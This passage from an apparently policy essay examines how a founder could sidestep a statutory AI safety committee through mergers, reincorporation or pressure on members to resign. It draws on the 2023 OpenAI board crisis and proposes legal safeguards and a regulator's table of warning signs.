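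A merger could achieve the same thing. The founder creates an empty company and merges Larkfield into it under an agreement that names a new board. The three members lose their seats when the old company ceases to exist, without a vote to remove them. The other shareholders receive equivalent shares, so they have little reason to object. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* covers directors, charter amendments, mergers and asset sales in four separate subchapters, so a drafter who amends only the removal rule leaves this route open.

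Mergers can come up quickly in a crisis. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but the companies did not merge.

The clause that closes this route would require any successor company to keep the committee, its members and any delay in force, whether the change was a merger, a conversion or a sale of the business. Some buyers would offer less as a result. A buyer that already had a protected committee would end up with two, so the law should let it combine them with the trust's consent.

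Larkfield could also reincorporate in the Cayman Islands, which would end any protection that came only from a Delaware statute. The move would not help the founder if the law instead applied to any company that trained or released frontier models in the United States. Foreign developers would then have to follow the rule too, and some might keep their models out of the country. Even then, American law could not bind a company that gave up American customers and did all its work abroad.

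### Pressing members to resign

The founder might also persuade the three members to leave. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman went this way in November 2023.

On Friday 17 November, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner later testified that the reason was "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. In a resignation statement, Toner (2023) denied that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

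By Monday more than 700 of the 770 employees were planning to quit, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*. Microsoft, a major investor, had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Sutskever changed sides that day. He expressed regret and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He later testified that he had signed the staff's letter to try to save the company from destruction.

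Toner also said, in Robison's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023), that a company lawyer warned that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her duties if she did not resign immediately. Toner thought that even the company's collapse might be consistent with its mission.

Altman's conditions for returning included the departure of the old board and a say in choosing the new one, with approval from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Luciano-Adams reports. Altman returned four days after the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Altman stressed in court that the outgoing board itself had rehired him and appointed its successor. In 2024 he had admitted on a podcast that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work."

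For-cause protection would probably not have kept the three in their seats, because it restricts removal and these directors resigned. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that a later review found the board had acted within its discretion, so cause would have been hard to show anyway. Even with the strongest protection, they would have had to choose between resigning and overseeing a company that had lost most of its staff.

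Larkfield's committee might have an easier time, since a ninety-day delay is less likely to cause a staff revolt than the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But three part-time members could still give in to angry investors and lawyers' letters, and a law can weaken some of that pressure:

- It can state that a safety decision made in good faith is never a breach of a director's duty, which would answer the kind of warning Toner described.
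- It can give the committee its own lawyer at the company's expense.
- It can make a resignation take effect only after thirty days and require the member to explain it to a regulator in confidence.
- It can keep any delay in force whoever leaves, and give the seat to a substitute whom the trust has already chosen, so that the founder cannot bargain over the successor.

The company would be paying for advice against its own interests, and careless members would have less to fear from lawsuits. The thirty days would be unpleasant for someone ill or exhausted, and a member who wanted to leave might do no work in that time.

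No clause can close this route completely. The law cannot make committee members stay in a job they have decided to leave, and their substitutes would face the same pressure. The law also should not stop employees from moving to another company, even though their threat to do so was the most powerful one against OpenAI's board.

### What a regulator would notice

Many of these moves would leave some trace, but a regulator might learn of them too late. The law should therefore require the company to report changes to the committee's membership, rules, budget and staff before they take effect, and let the committee report directly to the regulator every quarter.

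| Route | Sign of trouble | Can a law close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving or enlarging the committee, or changing its quorum or votes | A board resolution or charter amendment soon after a delay | Yes |
| Narrowing the remit | An "update" that performs far better than the model it replaces, with no committee decision on file | Mostly, if someone keeps the definitions current |
| Cutting pay, budget or staff | Spending or staff numbers that fall between quarterly reports | Mostly, though some reorganisations will be hard to judge |
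| Withholding information | Requests that go unanswered for weeks, or incidents that reach the press before the committee | Only partly |
| Moving the model to an affiliate | A new subsidiary that signs a large computing contract or hires the same engineers | Yes, for companies under the same control |
| Merging | Merger papers that do not mention the committee | Yes |
| Reincorporating abroad | A filing to convert the company or move its parent overseas | Only while the company works or sells in the United States |
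| Pressing members to resign | Two resignations within weeks of a delay, or a staff letter demanding them | No, but it can control who takes the seat |

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A member may resign because of illness, and a company may cut safety staff as part of wider layoffs. Timing is a useful test. If Larkfield has reorganised its testing team once in three years and does so again two weeks after the committee delays a model, the regulator should ask why before the ninety days run out.
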